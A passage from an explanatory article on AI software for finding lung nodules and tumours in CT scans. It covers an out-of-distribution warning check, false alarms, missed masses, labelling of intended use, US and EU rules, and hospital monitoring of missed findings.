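| Blood clots in the lungs | 0.958 | 15.2% | 25.7% |
| Chest scans of patients without COVID-19 | 0.933 | 25.5% | 43.2% |
| Kidney cancer | 1.000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Healthy pancreas | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The check almost always detected a scan of the wrong part of the body. It was less reliable for other chest conditions, especially those it had not been trained on, which are more like an unfamiliar lung tumour. The alternatives the researchers tried generally did worse.

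False warnings could also make such a check hard to use, because radiologists might soon start to ignore its warnings. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar and the check catches 74 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, it will produce 495 false warnings, and only 13% of its warnings will be right.

The check can't be relied on to catch a mass the model has missed, because it examines only the tissue around whatever the model has marked. If the model marks nothing, as happened with about 10% of the unfamiliar scans, the check has nothing to examine. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating a blank result as a warning. That would work for patients with a confirmed tumour who are about to have radiotherapy, but not in screening, where most results should be blank. The model might also mark a small nodule in one lung and miss a mass in the other. The check would then examine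 the nodule and might find nothing unusual.

Li and colleagues cite research showing that checking scans one by one for unfamiliar features can miss a harmful change in the mix of patients. If a cancer clinic starts using a screening product, for example, each large tumour may resemble a few in the product's training data, but the clinic's scans will include many more of them.

AuntMinnieEurope reports that the paediatric radiologist Paul Yi has called for safeguards that warn users when they cannot trust an AI system's output. The lung tumour check is a step towards this, but its results do not show that users can trust an output when no warning appears. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did not test the check on unusually large tumours.

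### Limits of use and monitoring after sale

Some gaps will remain when a product goes on sale, and its instructions should list them. One commercial program in LUNA16 was approved in the US only for finding solid nodules. It scored 0.775 on solid nodules and 0.033 on hazy (non-solid) ones. Buyers could not see this weakness in its overall score of 0.715, but they could tell from the approved use not to rely on it for hazy nodules.

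A size limit is harder to follow because staff cannot identify the scans with masses in advance. Instructions could instead tell radiologists to search for masses themselves before they open the software's results. The instructions should also list the settings in which the manufacturer has tested the product. It is unclear whether the same AI can serve both screening and routine scans, according to *Evaluation of AI Detection of Lung Nodules in Routine Chest CTs* (Wakelin, Mollink and colleagues, 2026), published by the imaging company DeepHealth.

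US rules already require much of this for software that marks possible lesions, including lung nodules on X-rays. Section 892.2070 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail, and summarise results by factors such as lesion characteristics and disease stage. But the rule sets no minimum number of large lesions and ties testing to the intended use, so the maker of a nodule detector could presumably leave masses out of the tests.

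In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to state a product's intended purpose and limitations, and to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The AI Act also requires representative training data, instructions that disclose known limits on accuracy, and a monitoring plan. These rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

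Manufacturers must also report serious incidents, but these reports are a poor way to find missed masses. If a radiologist notices the mass, the patient comes to no harm and there may be nothing to report. In the US, manufacturers must report certain malfunctions even when nobody is hurt, but a malfunction means a failure to perform as intended. A company that sells its product only for nodules could argue that missing a mass is not a malfunction.

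Hospitals can find these misses more directly by searching radiologists' reports for masses and checking whether the software marked them. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 chest CT scans a year and 2% show a mass. It would collect 59 masses in less than four months, and would notice a failure as large as the Plusman product's almost immediately.

This comparison omits masses that both the radiologist and the software missed. It can also make the software look better than it is if radiologists rely on its output too much. Hospitals could reduce the second problem by having radiologists record their findings on a sample of scans before they see the software's marks. They would need to check later cancer diagnoses against the earlier scans to find masses that both the radiologist and the software missed.
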